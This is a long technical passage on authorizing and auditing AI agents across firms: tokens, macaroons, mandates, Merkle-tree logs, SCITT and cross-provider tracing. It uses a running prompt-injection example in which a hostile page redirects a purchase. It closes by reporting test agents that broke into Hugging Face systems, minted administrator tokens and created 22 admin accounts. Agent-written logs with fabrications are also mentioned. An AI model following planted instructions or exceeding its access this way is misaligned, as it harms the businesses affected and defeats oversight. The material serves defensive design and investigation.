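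These tokens are valid only inside one trust domain, so they can't carry Ana's authority from Firm A to C. They also protect the details only once C's token service has signed them. If the ordering interface misreports the quantity, the service may sign the wrong number. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding separate fields for the agent and for the person or system that started the task, so that C's invoicing program can read both.

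### The confused deputy

Suppose B's sourcing agent serves many customers through its own account at C, which has a credit limit of 50,000 euros. If C checks only the agent's permissions, the agent can spend up to 50,000 euros on a request made on Ana's behalf.

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

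The usual remedy is to allow only what everyone involved may do:

`allowed = Ana's permissions ∩ what she delegated ∩ the agent's permissions`

| | Largest order | Other permissions at C |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20,000 euros | See Firm A's invoices, change its delivery address |
| What Ana delegated | 5,000 euros | See Firm A's invoices |
| B's sourcing agent | 50,000 euros | Read price lists |
| Allowed | 5,000 euros | None |

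C needs to know both Ana and the agent to apply this rule, so it has good reason to refuse impersonation tokens. C can't include the purchasing agent in the calculation, because that agent appears only in the history. If Firm A limits that agent to orders of up to 2,000 euros, Firm A's server has to put the lower limit in the grant. Schwenkschuster and colleagues require servers to check that a new grant gives no more access than the token it replaces.

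If everyone involved had permission to choose a delivery address, the rule wouldn't have stopped the planted instruction that sent Ana's bearings to the wrong warehouse.

### Limits that nobody can remove

With identity chaining, C depends on B to pass on Ana's limit unchanged. Macaroons, a type of token that researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, avoid this dependence. Any holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, but later holders can't remove them.

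It relies on an HMAC, a short code that someone can compute from a message only if they have the right key. C issues a macaroon for Firm A's customer account, using a secret key K:

`s₀ = HMAC(K, "Firm A, token 731")`

Firm A's purchasing agent adds two restrictions, each time using the previous code as the key:

`s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "price at most 5,000 euros")`  
`s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only part 6204")`

It sends B the text and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. B's agent can add a third restriction, such as "before 18:00 today", in the same way. When the order arrives, C starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the code it received. It then checks the order against every restriction.

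To remove the price limit, B would need s₀, which it can't compute from s₂. Adding "price at most 9,000 euros" doesn't help either, because the limit of 5,000 still applies. C can therefore be sure, without contacting Firm A or trusting B, that B hasn't removed any limit Firm A set. But C can't tell whether Firm A or B added a particular restriction, or whether Ana asked for it, since a macaroon doesn't record who added each one.

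Only C can check this macaroon, because only C has K. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. Firm A can issue the token itself, and any supplier with Firm A's public key can check it. This suits Ana's purchase better, since nobody knows in advance which supplier B will pick. Both formats normally work as bearer tokens, so B's agent must keep the token secret.

### Two orders of 3,000 euros

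Now suppose B's agent works on two parts of the task in parallel and sends C two orders for 3,000 euros each, both with a copy of the macaroon. C checks each order separately, finds that 3,000 is less than 5,000, and accepts both. Firm A owes 6,000 euros, although nobody forged or altered anything.

The restriction describes one order at a time, and a token can't know about its copies. C has to keep a running total for token 731 and accept an order only if:

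`already spent + new price ≤ 5,000`

C also has to check and update the total in one step. If two of C's servers both read that nothing has been spent before either writes the new total, both will accept.

If the second order goes to a competing supplier under a similar token, neither supplier can enforce the spending limit from its own total. Firm A is the obvious candidate to track spending across both. Macaroons allow this because Firm A can add a restriction requiring each order to have a fresh confirmation from Firm A's budget service. The service sets aside 3,000 euros for the first order, leaving 2,000. That is too little for the second order, so the service refuses to confirm it and the supplier rejects it.

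However, no supplier can accept an order while the budget service is down. Firm A could avoid the service by issuing two tokens for 2,500 euros each, but then the original order for 4,720 euros would fail.

### Signed purchase mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, uses signed documents called mandates to give C something that Ana herself signed, which neither OAuth nor macaroons do. In the original version, if Ana is present when the purchase is completed, C signs the contents of the basket and Ana signs her approval with a key on her own device. C then has Ana's signature on 400 bearings at 4,720 euros, which is much stronger evidence than B's statement that she agreed to something.

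But Ana gave the job to an agent so that she wouldn't have to be there. She instead signs an intent mandate in advance, which describes what she wants and sets limits such as the price and an expiry time, and the agent later shows it to the seller. The mandate proves that Ana set the price limit, but two orders of 3,000 euros would each comply with it, so somebody still has to track the total. The card issuer could do this if both payments go through it, but not if C delivers an order on credit and invoices a month later.

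### Withdrawing permission

At 09:10 Ana learns that the conveyor will be scrapped, and she cancels the purchase. C may not find out for some time.

C's ordering system can check a signed access token in two ways. It can verify the signature and expiry time itself, which is fast but doesn't show whether the token has been cancelled. Or it can ask the authorisation server whether the token is still active (called introspection in OAuth). That takes an extra message for every order, and the server has to be available.

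Even introspection doesn't help much here, because C asks its own server and Ana cancelled at Firm A's. Jones and colleagues write that exchanging one token for another doesn't tightly link the two, and that cancelling the first doesn't generally cancel the second.

Suppose Firm A's server refuses all exchanges from 09:10, but B's server had issued a one-hour token for the sourcing agent at 09:09. At 10:08 the sourcing agent can still exchange that token for a grant, and C's server can issue another one-hour token in return for the grant. C could then accept the order until 11:08, almost two hours after Ana cancelled. If access tokens last one minute, as in the example by Schwenkschuster and colleagues, the delay shrinks to about three minutes.

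Schwenkschuster and colleagues also advise against having C's server issue refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens without asking Firm A or B again. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow transaction tokens to outlive the token they came from, so access inside C can last a few minutes longer.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend that companies also send one another warnings. Under the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, Firm A could notify B and C that Ana had withdrawn her permission, and both would have to stop using their stored tokens. The warning reaches C only if C has subscribed to Firm A's warnings or B passes it on.

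The budget service from the previous example would also solve this problem. Once Ana cancels, it stops confirming orders, so every supplier that requires its confirmation will refuse them immediately.

### Proving compliance without revealing the limit

Most of these methods show C that Ana would pay up to 5,000 euros. C might use this the next time it sets a price for Firm A.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose using a zero-knowledge proof to show that a request meets a policy without revealing the private values behind it. C would see an identifier for the agent, hashes of the request and its context, an identifier for the policy, a single-use number and a time. The proof would show that the agent knows private data satisfying four conditions:

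`valid = principal ∧ request ∧ context ∧ policy`

The first condition ties the proof to the agent's secret key, the second to this order, and the third to the circumstances in which the agent placed it. The fourth requires the order to meet the policy, for example "the price is no higher than the customer's limit". If C leaves out the second condition, B's agent could attach a proof for an order of 400 bearings to an order of 4,000.

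The four conditions don't by themselves establish where the limit came from. If the policy only compares the price with a secret number, a dishonest agent can set that number to a million. The policy would also have to check Firm A's signature on the limit, inside the proof. Two proofs for two orders of 3,000 euros would both be valid, because Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández leave anything that depends on earlier requests to a separate check.

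They also warn that a system may approve one action and then carry out a different one. This matters less for C than for most receivers, because C both checks the order and fills it. It can hash the order it is about to ship and compare the result with the hash in the proof.

The prototype uses Groth16, an established proof system, and shows that parts of this can be built. It doesn't yet include the context condition, and the model covers one agent and one receiver, not a chain through Firms A and B. For comparison, the paper cites a system by Prakash that passes on authority through a chain of signed tokens, without zero-knowledge proofs, and adds less than a millisecond for verification. For most orders, C and Firm A would probably prefer this simpler method and accept that C learns the limit.

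### What did Ana approve?

The evidence can't be more precise than Ana's original approval. The token above has the scope `orders.create`, which a consent screen might describe as "place orders on your behalf". If Ana clicks "approve" while thinking of 400 bearings, the agent also gets permission to order office chairs. Asking her to approve every order would fix this, but people who get twenty such requests a day will stop reading them.

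Ana's words also have to be turned into a list of permissions, and no scope exists for "the bearings that fit our conveyor". Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for access. In practice, the agent's own model will probably do the planning. If the model misinterprets her request, the agent will ask for the wrong permissions, and the only check is Ana's glance at the consent screen.

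### May Ana buy on behalf of Firm A?

Finally, even when every signature in the chain is valid, Ana's approval is of little use to C if she has no right to commit Firm A's money.

Public records don't help much yet. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports how Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated existing government infrastructure at a webinar on 11 November 2026:

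| What a government service needs to establish | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who the person approving the action is | Strong |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial |
| Whether someone may represent a company | Weak |
| Whether this action is within the agent's authority | "To be built" |

These are one specialist's broad ratings of public systems, and a particular country may do much better. Finland has a service that lets websites check in real time whether someone may act for another person or an organisation. Elsewhere, administrative records are often the only proof that Ana may represent Firm A.

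Eichholtzer also wrote that a record of authority should show the principal, the agent, the limits, who granted the authority, whether the agent may pass it on, and whether one person can act alone. Businesses often require more than one person's approval. If Firm A requires two signatures for anything above 4,000 euros, Ana's approval alone isn't enough for an order of 4,720 euros. An ordinary OAuth token's `sub` field holds only one name, so it can't identify both signers.

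The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has set up a group to work on these questions, but the group prepares material for standards and doesn't issue them. The agent identifiers that NIST asked for in August 2026 would help C find out who is behind an order, but not whether that person has the authority to sign for the company.

For now, C and Firm A can settle most of this in a contract. Firm A agrees to pay for any order that comes with a valid grant from its authorisation server, up to a stated amount, whoever at Firm A approved it. C then doesn't have to check Ana's job title, and Firm A has a good reason to control who can get a grant. The contract doesn't cover an order that reaches C with only B's signature, so C should ask for Firm A's signature before it ships on credit.

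## How do tamper-evident logs work, and what can they leave out?

Suppose Firm A's accountant questions C's invoice five months after the order. The access tokens have expired and B has restarted its agent many times, so nobody can repeat the checks C made when the order arrived. Everyone has to rely on records made at the time. B wrote most of those records and may now want to change them.

### From a signed entry to a hash chain

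B's program could sign each log entry, such as "09:31, ordered 400 bearings from C at 4,720 euros for Ana, Firm A". Someone without the signing key then can't change the price unnoticed, but B has the key and can sign a new version. Anyone who can write to the disk can also delete the entry unnoticed, because the signatures on the other entries stay valid.

A hash chain ties each entry e to the ones before it:

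`c₀ = 0`  
`cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)`

This is the same operation that extends a measurement register, so changing, deleting or reordering entries changes every later value.

B can still recalculate the whole chain, so the chain protects Firm A only if someone outside B has a copy of a recent value. If B sends Firm A the latest value every hour, B can rewrite the 09:31 order undetected until it sends the 10:00 value. After that, Firm A can detect a change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a logging system for agents that instead records such values on a blockchain. It does this in the background and aims to add less than a millisecond per event.

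### Proving that one entry is in the log

A chain is inefficient if Firm A wants to check only its own order, because A needs every later entry to compute the latest value from that order. Even if B sent only a 32-byte hash of each later entry, checking an early order in a log of 1,048,576 entries would require about 34 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash is left, the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the two kinds of hash like this:

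`leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)`  
`node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)`

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. With seven entries, numbered from 0, the tree looks like this:

```
                root
             /        \
        N0123          N456
        /   \          /  \
     N01     N23    N45    L6
     / \     / \    / \
   L0  L1  L2  L3  L4  L5
```

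Suppose Firm A's order is entry 3. B sends Firm A the hashes L2, N01 and N456, and Firm A calculates:

1. `L3 = H(0x00 ‖ order)`
2. `N23 = H(0x01 ‖ L2 ‖ L3)`
3. `N0123 = H(0x01 ‖ N01 ‖ N23)`
4. `root = H(0x01 ‖ N0123 ‖ N456)`

If the result equals the root the log's operator signed, the order is in the log. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. B can't realistically fake one for a missing order, because it would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root.

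The proof contains at most one hash for each level of the tree. A log with 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels, so the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds 32 bytes to the proof.

L2 is the hash of a neighbouring entry, which may be another customer's order. Firm A could guess likely orders and hash each one until it found a match, so B should add a random number to every entry before hashing it.

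### Two histories of the same log

The operator periodically signs the current root, with the number of entries and the time. This signed tree head commits the operator to the log's contents at that moment. As the log grows, a consistency proof shows that it still contains all the earlier entries, unchanged and in the same order.

If Firm A saved a tree head when the log had four entries, it already has the root N0123, so B only has to send N456. Firm A calculates `H(0x01 ‖ N0123 ‖ N456)` and compares the result with the new root. If B had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the two wouldn't match.

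If the old log had three entries, its root was `H(0x01 ‖ N01 ‖ L2)` and the proof is slightly longer. B sends L2, L3, N01 and N456. Firm A uses N01 and L2 to reproduce the old root, and all four hashes to reproduce the new one. For the log of 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

A dishonest operator can get around this by keeping two logs. B could show Firm A a log in which entry 3 is an order for 4,720 euros, and show B's auditor a log in which the same order is for 4,200 euros. Both logs grow correctly, and both readers receive valid proofs. Engineers call this a split view, or equivocation.

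If Firm A and the auditor compare tree heads that cover the same number of entries, they will find two different roots, both signed by B. They can show these to anyone as proof of misconduct. If the tree heads cover different numbers of entries, they can ask B for a consistency proof, which B won't be able to produce.

Most readers of a log don't know one another, so independent organisations called witnesses can compare tree heads for them. A witness remembers the last tree head it saw and signs the next one only if given a valid consistency proof. It doesn't check whether the entries are correct. Suppose Firm A and the auditor accept only tree heads that three of the same five witnesses have signed. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so B can't get enough signatures on both histories unless a witness breaks the rules.

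### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency uses these methods to monitor the certificates that identify websites. Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and nearly any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a certificate for Google's domains. Browsers such as Chrome now reject a public certificate unless it comes with evidence that someone submitted it to public logs. Google can check those logs for certificates it didn't order.

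Laurie and colleagues describe an experimental version, and the logs that browsers rely on still follow an earlier one with the same kind of tree. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. The operator may also hand out a tree head as old as this delay, so a false certificate can be in use for twice the delay (two days if the delay is 24 hours) before anyone sees it in the log.

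Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs don't detect false certificates, so someone has to read the entries and act on them. They also leave open how readers should compare tree heads, a process they call "gossip", and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The deployed precedent therefore didn't come with a complete solution to split views.

### SCITT, the general form

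SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) extends the idea to any signed statement. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) treats Certificate Transparency as a special case of SCITT. An issuer signs a statement, for example about a software release, and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt.

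*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues) defines the format of the receipt. The receipt contains a signed inclusion proof, so C can check it without contacting the service. The service has to register the statement before it releases the receipt, whereas the timestamp in Certificate Transparency is a promise to log the certificate later.

| | Certificate Transparency | SCITT |
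|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Sends the certificate with the certificates above it, up to a root that the log accepts | Sends a statement whose signed part identifies the issuer and the subject |
| Log operator | Adds each accepted certificate within the promised delay and keeps publishing signed tree heads | Verifies the issuer's signature, applies a policy that is itself in the log, and keeps enough information for others to repeat the checks |
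| Monitor or auditor | Fetches every new entry, checks the log against the signed tree head, and looks for suspicious certificates | Replays the log, repeats the registration checks, and compares the log with known receipts |

If B used SCITT for its agent's actions, each entry could be a statement about one order. To keep competitors from reading its customers' orders, B could put a hash of the order in the statement instead of the text. In a dispute, Firm A would show the text to whoever has to settle it.

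SCITT requires a service to show everyone the same sequence of statements. It lets the service choose how to ensure this, for instance with trusted hardware, an agreement protocol between several machines, or cryptographic evidence. Before C relies on a service's receipts, it should find out which method the service uses and who checks it.

The IETF published the SCITT architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard. In late November, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed a programming interface awaiting publication and another receipt format due for review on 17 December. It also listed 39 related drafts from individuals, more than a dozen with "agent" in the title. One covers an AI system's refusals, and another links a decision to an independent evaluation of it against policy. The working group hasn't adopted any of these drafts, so two companies that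 use SCITT for their agents may still be unable to interpret each other's entries.

### Action evidence packages

SCITT doesn't specify what a record of an agent's action should contain. Sokolov uses the term "action evidence package" for a signed, append-only record of what an agent did, who or what authorised it, which inputs and tools the agent used, and the outcome. B's own software writes the package, so if somebody has replaced that software, the record can have a valid signature and still be wrong. Sokolov compares such a record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, as opposed to a flight recorder sealed by its manufacturer.

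The proposal combines the record with remote attestation. The machine's security chip signs a hash of the outcome and a fresh nonce along with its measurements. A reviewer then judges separately whether someone authorised the action and whether the machine was in the expected state. Sokolov is most interested in the case where the action looks authorised but the measurements are wrong, because the written record alone would show no problem.

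The test described earlier detected altered and outdated evidence, but it used a software TPM and no real agent. Sokolov invented a record that was authorised by design, so the test produced only three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts. The checker also didn't trace the signing key to a chip maker. The test therefore doesn't show whether a real agent's records would be complete or correct.

Even with real hardware, the signature would only tie an outcome to a machine. A reviewer usually couldn't confirm the outcome by rerunning the model. Sokolov notes that an exact repeat would require the settings, the state of the random number generator, and calculations that round numbers the same way each time.

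### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries. It is complete if it contains every action it is meant to cover, and it is true if the entries are correct. Hash chains, Merkle trees and witnesses protect only integrity.

Suppose the sourcing agent places a second order, for 3,000 euros with one of C's competitors, and B's program doesn't log it. Every proof remains valid because the order was never in the tree. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the omission either, since an order that never received a number leaves no gap.

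*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states as a formal result that a log cannot establish that an agent complied with its permissions if the operator can leave actions out. The auditor would see the same entries, signatures and outside checkpoints whether the agent complied or also did something forbidden that the operator omitted. A violation is easier to show, because one authenticated action and a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do can be enough.

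The paper also cites an experiment from another preprint, in which the log that the program running an agent kept about itself had 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over this log flagged none of them, because a hash chain protects only what the program puts into it. A log kept outside the program flagged all 28, but it can do so only for actions it can observe. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges this limit and explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

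B's program can also log something false, for example that Ana approved 50,000 euros. A transparency service would register this like any other statement, and Birkholz and colleagues write that registration only proves that the issuer made it. Registration is still useful because B can't later withdraw the statement or deny having signed it, so Firm A can use it against B if someone at Firm A finds it.

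A wrong clock can make a log entry misleading even when its issuer is honest. Suppose the clock on B's machine is 40 minutes slow, Ana cancels the purchase at 09:10, and the agent orders at 09:35. The entry gives the time as 08:55, so the order seems to precede the cancellation. The entry's position in the log doesn't show which came first, because neither Certificate Transparency nor SCITT guarantees that entries are in the order their issuers signed them.

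An outside log with a reliable clock can help narrow down when B wrote an entry. If B has to include the log's latest tree head in each entry, and this entry includes one first published at 09:30, B can't have written the entry before 09:30. If a tree head signed at 09:40 covers the entry, B had written it by then. The stated time of 08:55 must be wrong. These limits apply only to when B wrote the entry, and the agent may have acted earlier.

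If an intruder copies B's signing key on Monday and B notices on Thursday, the log may contain three days of false entries with valid signatures. But the intruder can't insert an order among last week's entries without changing a root that other people have saved. Earlier entries remain as reliable as they were, so B has to investigate only those from Monday onward. B might discover the theft sooner by watching the log for statements it didn't make, as Google does for certificates.

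Someone could also steal the transparency service's key and sign false receipts. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the service restore the log to its state before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. Honest issuers would presumably have to resubmit anything they had registered since the theft.

Finally, the agent may log its own reasons. After reading the hostile page from the earlier example, the model might write, "Chose C for the lowest price; C now delivers through its regional warehouse." The log preserves this text, but it doesn't show that the warehouse belongs to C, or that these were the reasons for the choice, since a language model can generate a plausible explanation for almost any order.

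An investigator would learn more from the pages the agent read and the tool calls it made, because they would include the hidden instruction. The timing of B's records also matters. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports guidance that systems should record each event when it occurs, not reconstruct it after the task is finished.

### Recording outside the agent

B can make omissions harder by moving logging out of the agent's program. All the agent's requests would pass through a gateway that logs each order before forwarding it. An agent that follows a planted instruction can't skip this step.

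*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Before an action can run, the infrastructure records the action, the principal, the permissions, the policy version and the decision in an append-only log. The paper calls this audit trail complete because no action can run without a record.

That is true only of actions that go through the gateway. If the agent's machine also has a direct internet connection and an API key that C accepts from anywhere, the agent can order without leaving an entry. B, which runs the gateway, could also switch off the recording, although remote attestation can give outsiders evidence of which gateway software B started. Because the gateway records an order before sending it, a crash between the two steps leaves an entry for an order that never went out, so the gateway needs to write another entry when it receives C's reply.

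This kind of recording also makes the agent wait whenever the log is slow or unavailable. B's engineers may be tempted to let orders through unrecorded during busy periods, which is why *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* asks whether records stay complete under real load.

C can also enforce logging. Birkholz and colleagues advise receivers to accept signed statements only if they can find receipts from a service they trust. If C rejects every order without a receipt, B can't keep its orders with C out of the log. Browsers similarly pressure certificate authorities to log certificates. But C's rule doesn't affect orders that B's agent places with other suppliers.

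### Receipts from both sides

C has its own record of the order, and B can't edit it. Suppose B signs every order, and C replies with a signed receipt that contains a hash of the order, the agent's name and the time. If both companies log what they signed, Firm A can compare the two logs:

| B's log | C's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Order for 4,720 euros | Receipt with a matching hash | Both agree on what B sent |
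| No entry | Receipt for an order | B left the order out, or someone else used B's key |
| Order for 4,720 euros | No entry | The order never arrived, or C left it out |
| No entry | No entry | There was no order, or both left it out |

One company can no longer hide an order alone, but matching logs can still be wrong. B and C may have identical records of an order for the wrong bearings, and neither was present when Ana gave her instructions.

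*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiver of an agent's action sign a receipt and submit it to a log, where the agent's owner can look for it. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log's operator returned every receipt the owner asked for. If the operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, those ten still pass every check.

The owner can download and search the whole log, which takes a lot of resources but doesn't rely on the operator to select the right entries. Or suppliers can submit each receipt to several independent logs, and the owner can query them all. An operator could then hide a receipt only if the operators of all the other logs that have it cooperated.

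Neither method would reveal the 3,000-euro order if the competitor doesn't issue receipts. Firm A could address this by requiring in its contract with B that the sourcing agent buy only from suppliers that sign and log a receipt for every order.

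## Can delegation be reconstructed across machines and providers after the event?

Suppose C delivered the bearings to the wrong warehouse and Firm A refuses to pay. Firm A says its purchasing agent gave the factory's address. C has an order with the warehouse's address on it. B says its sourcing agent only passed on what Firm A sent. Five months later, an investigator tries to follow the order back to Ana. Five companies hold the records:

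| Holder | What it probably recorded | Identifiers in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Ana's request and approval, the message to B's agent | Ana's account, the purchasing agent, Ana's token, the grant for B |
| Cloud 1 | Credentials it issued to the purchasing agent, network connections | The agent's role or workload, B's network address |
| Provider B | Firm A's message, the web pages the agent read, the model's output, the order | The sourcing agent, the grant for B, B's token, the grant for C |
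| Cloud 2 | When the sourcing agent's machine started, its credentials, network connections | The agent's role or workload, C's network address |
| Supplier C | The order, the decision to accept it, the delivery | The sourcing agent, the grant for C, C's token, the order number |

The two clouds normally carry encrypted traffic, so their records can show that B's machine contacted C at 09:31 but not what it ordered.

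### Joining the records by token

B's agent may place hundreds of orders a day under the same agent identifier, so the investigator needs something more specific. Most tokens contain a unique identifier, the `jti` field. With the chained exchanges described earlier, five tokens and grants connect Ana to the order:

`Ana's token → grant for B → B's token → grant for C → C's token → order`

Each company's server receives one of these and issues the next. If each server logs the identifier it received together with the one it issued, Firm A's records connect Ana's token to the grant for B, and C's records connect the grant for C to the order. Only B's records connect the two grants.

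If B has gone bankrupt or deleted its logs, this is what remains:

| Conclusion | Without B's records |
|---|---|
| Ana approved a purchase of up to 5,000 euros | Firm A's records still show it |
| The purchasing agent contacted B | Firm A's log shows it, and cloud 1's connection records support it |
| B's sourcing agent ordered 400 bearings for the warehouse | C can show it, if it kept the signed order |
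| The order resulted from Ana's request | The investigator can only infer it from the time, quantity and names |
| Firm A gave the factory's address | Only Firm A's own records support it |
| A hostile web page caused the change of address | Nobody can show it |

Inferring the link between a request and an order may be good enough if Firm A bought bearings only once that week. But if Firm A asked B for 400 bearings twice that morning, the investigator can't tell which request led to which order.

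To prove later what it sent to B, Firm A needs a receipt that B signed at the time. Firm A's own signed copy of the message isn't enough, because Firm A could have signed it after the event.

If B's agent had instead gone back to Firm A for a grant addressed to C, the same grant identifier would be in Firm A's and C's logs, and the two companies could connect Ana to the order without B. They still couldn't find out why the address changed.

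### Names and trace identifiers

A `jti` is unique only among the tokens of one issuer. Firms A and B could each issue a token numbered 731, so if a log contains only the number, the investigator may trace the wrong purchase. Carleton's draft therefore has servers interpret token and agent identifiers together with the issuer's name, and it keys audit records by issuer and agent together.

Engineers already use trace identifiers to follow a request through many programs. In the common Trace Context format, each program passes on a line like this one:

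`traceparent: 00-9f2c41d07be35a8846c01de2f7a3b915-3d90ae5172cb8f06-01`

The longest part of the line stays the same along the whole route, and the next part identifies the previous step. If every company in our example kept the line, the investigator could find most of the records with one search.

But the line is unsigned, and B's software could copy it onto an unrelated order. The format also allows B's software to start a new trace when a request arrives from outside. Companies use traces mainly to find faults, and often keep only a sample of them. A trace identifier is useful for finding records that belong together, but a `jti` inside a signed token is better evidence that they do.

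### The audit fields in AIMS

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues sets a minimum for audit records, which must also be tamper-evident. C's record of the order might look like this:

| Required information | C's entry | How C knows |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | B's sourcing agent | C checked the credential and the proof of possession |
| Delegated user or system, if any | Ana at Firm A | Copied from B's grant |
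| Resource or tool | The ordering interface | C's own system |
| Action and authorisation decision | Order for 400 bearings, accepted | C's own system, plus the signed order |
| Time and correlation identifier | 09:31, and the trace identifier | C's clock for the time; the identifier is copied from the request |
| Posture assessment or risk state that influenced the decision | Hardware evidence accepted | C's verifier, if C used one; otherwise B's issuer |
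| Remediation or revocation, and its cause | None | C knows what it blocked, but has to rely on others for the cause |

C can vouch for its own decision and, as far as B's issuer is reliable, for the agent's identity, but not for Ana's name. If the investigator finds "Ana" in both B's and C's logs, C's entry doesn't independently confirm B's. C could keep the investigator from assuming it does by recording who vouched for each value.

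The required fields also leave out facts this dispute depends on, such as Ana's limit, the purchasing agent and the model. Kasselman and colleagues want operators to be able to reconstruct a task's complete chain across services, including the delegated authority and the calls in between. The required fields allow this only if every company records the same correlation identifier or can link its own identifier to the next company's. The draft doesn't require B to pass Firm A's identifier on to C.

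They also repeat the standard OAuth advice to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. This is sensible while the token still works, because anyone who can read the log could steal it. But in the dispute, C needs B's signature on the grant, and the hash only lets C check a copy that B produces. C should therefore keep the expired grant in a separate encrypted store, together with the public key that verifies it, since B may have replaced that key by then.

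### What CloudTrail adds

AWS CloudTrail logs the calls that people and programs make to AWS in a customer's account. If cloud 2 is AWS and B's forty agents share a role, an ordinary entry shows that someone with that role read a file. With the per-agent identities that AWS previewed, B can attribute the action to an individual agent, according to Biometric Update.

Other fields identify people and vendors. AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026), written for its machine-learning service SageMaker AI, describes an `onBehalfOf` field. If the customer has switched on identity propagation, this field identifies the user behind an action as well as the role. AWS's *CloudTrail* (2025) describes `invokedByDelegate`, which marks actions by an outside vendor with temporary access to the account. That field wasn't designed for agents, but it would help B distinguish a vendor's agent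 from its own.

None of these fields covers the order itself, because the sourcing agent sends it to C, not to AWS. The closest entry would be the one made when the agent obtained a token for C. AWS (2026) says that customers can audit the use of its tokens for outside services through CloudTrail. A sample 15-minute token published by AWS has an issuer and an identifier (`jti`). C could log both and ask B to look for a matching entry, since C can't search B's account itself. But the subject in the sample is a role, so C couldn't tell from it which of the forty agents called.

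AWS's Credential Broker, in preview since 29 November 2026, obtains credentials for outside services such as Salesforce and Azure. According to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, an agent acting for a user gets only that user's permissions, so the outside service can enforce them and keep an audit trail. But if the service records only the user, an investigator can't tell from its log whether the user or the agent acted. The broker also renews tokens in the background after a single approval, so an entry in the user's name may date from long after the user last approved anything.

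Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that controlling agents and recording what they do gets harder outside AWS. Large companies will have agents on several clouds and need to govern them as one environment. She doesn't think the industry has fully solved that.

### How OpenAI's agents were linked to Hugging Face

Ana's agents at least use approved channels and attach credentials. In two cases in 2026, agents acted outside such channels.

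On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 events but says the company didn't know which language model was behind them. In a later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which it had reconstructed from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used.

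OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 explains how the two companies made the connection:

1. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
2. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test of its models. They saw no link to Hugging Face yet.
3. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account at a third company, which the agents had used for storage.
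4. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the intrusion. Its own investigation had also turned up the same outside account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

The stolen credentials linked the two companies' records, as a token identifier does in Ana's case, because the same strings appeared in both. OpenAI took the match to show only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The shared account and the hostname made this much more convincing.

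Signed agent identities would probably not have helped Hugging Face much with attribution. The agents used credentials that belonged to Hugging Face's users and were already exposed on the internet, so a log of authenticated callers would have listed those users. If Hugging Face had required proof of possession, the exposed tokens alone wouldn't have worked. That might have prevented some of the access but wouldn't have identified the agents' operator. OpenAI could have had a gateway sign outgoing requests, but a gateway can't sign requests that bypass it.

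Inside OpenAI, separate identities would have been more useful. Many test workloads shared one credential for an internal package server, so the credential couldn't show which agent had done what. Even separate credentials would have had limits, because agents also obtained a signing key and issued themselves administrator tokens that the server accepted. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A log entry under one of those accounts could be properly authenticated without helping to identify the agent.

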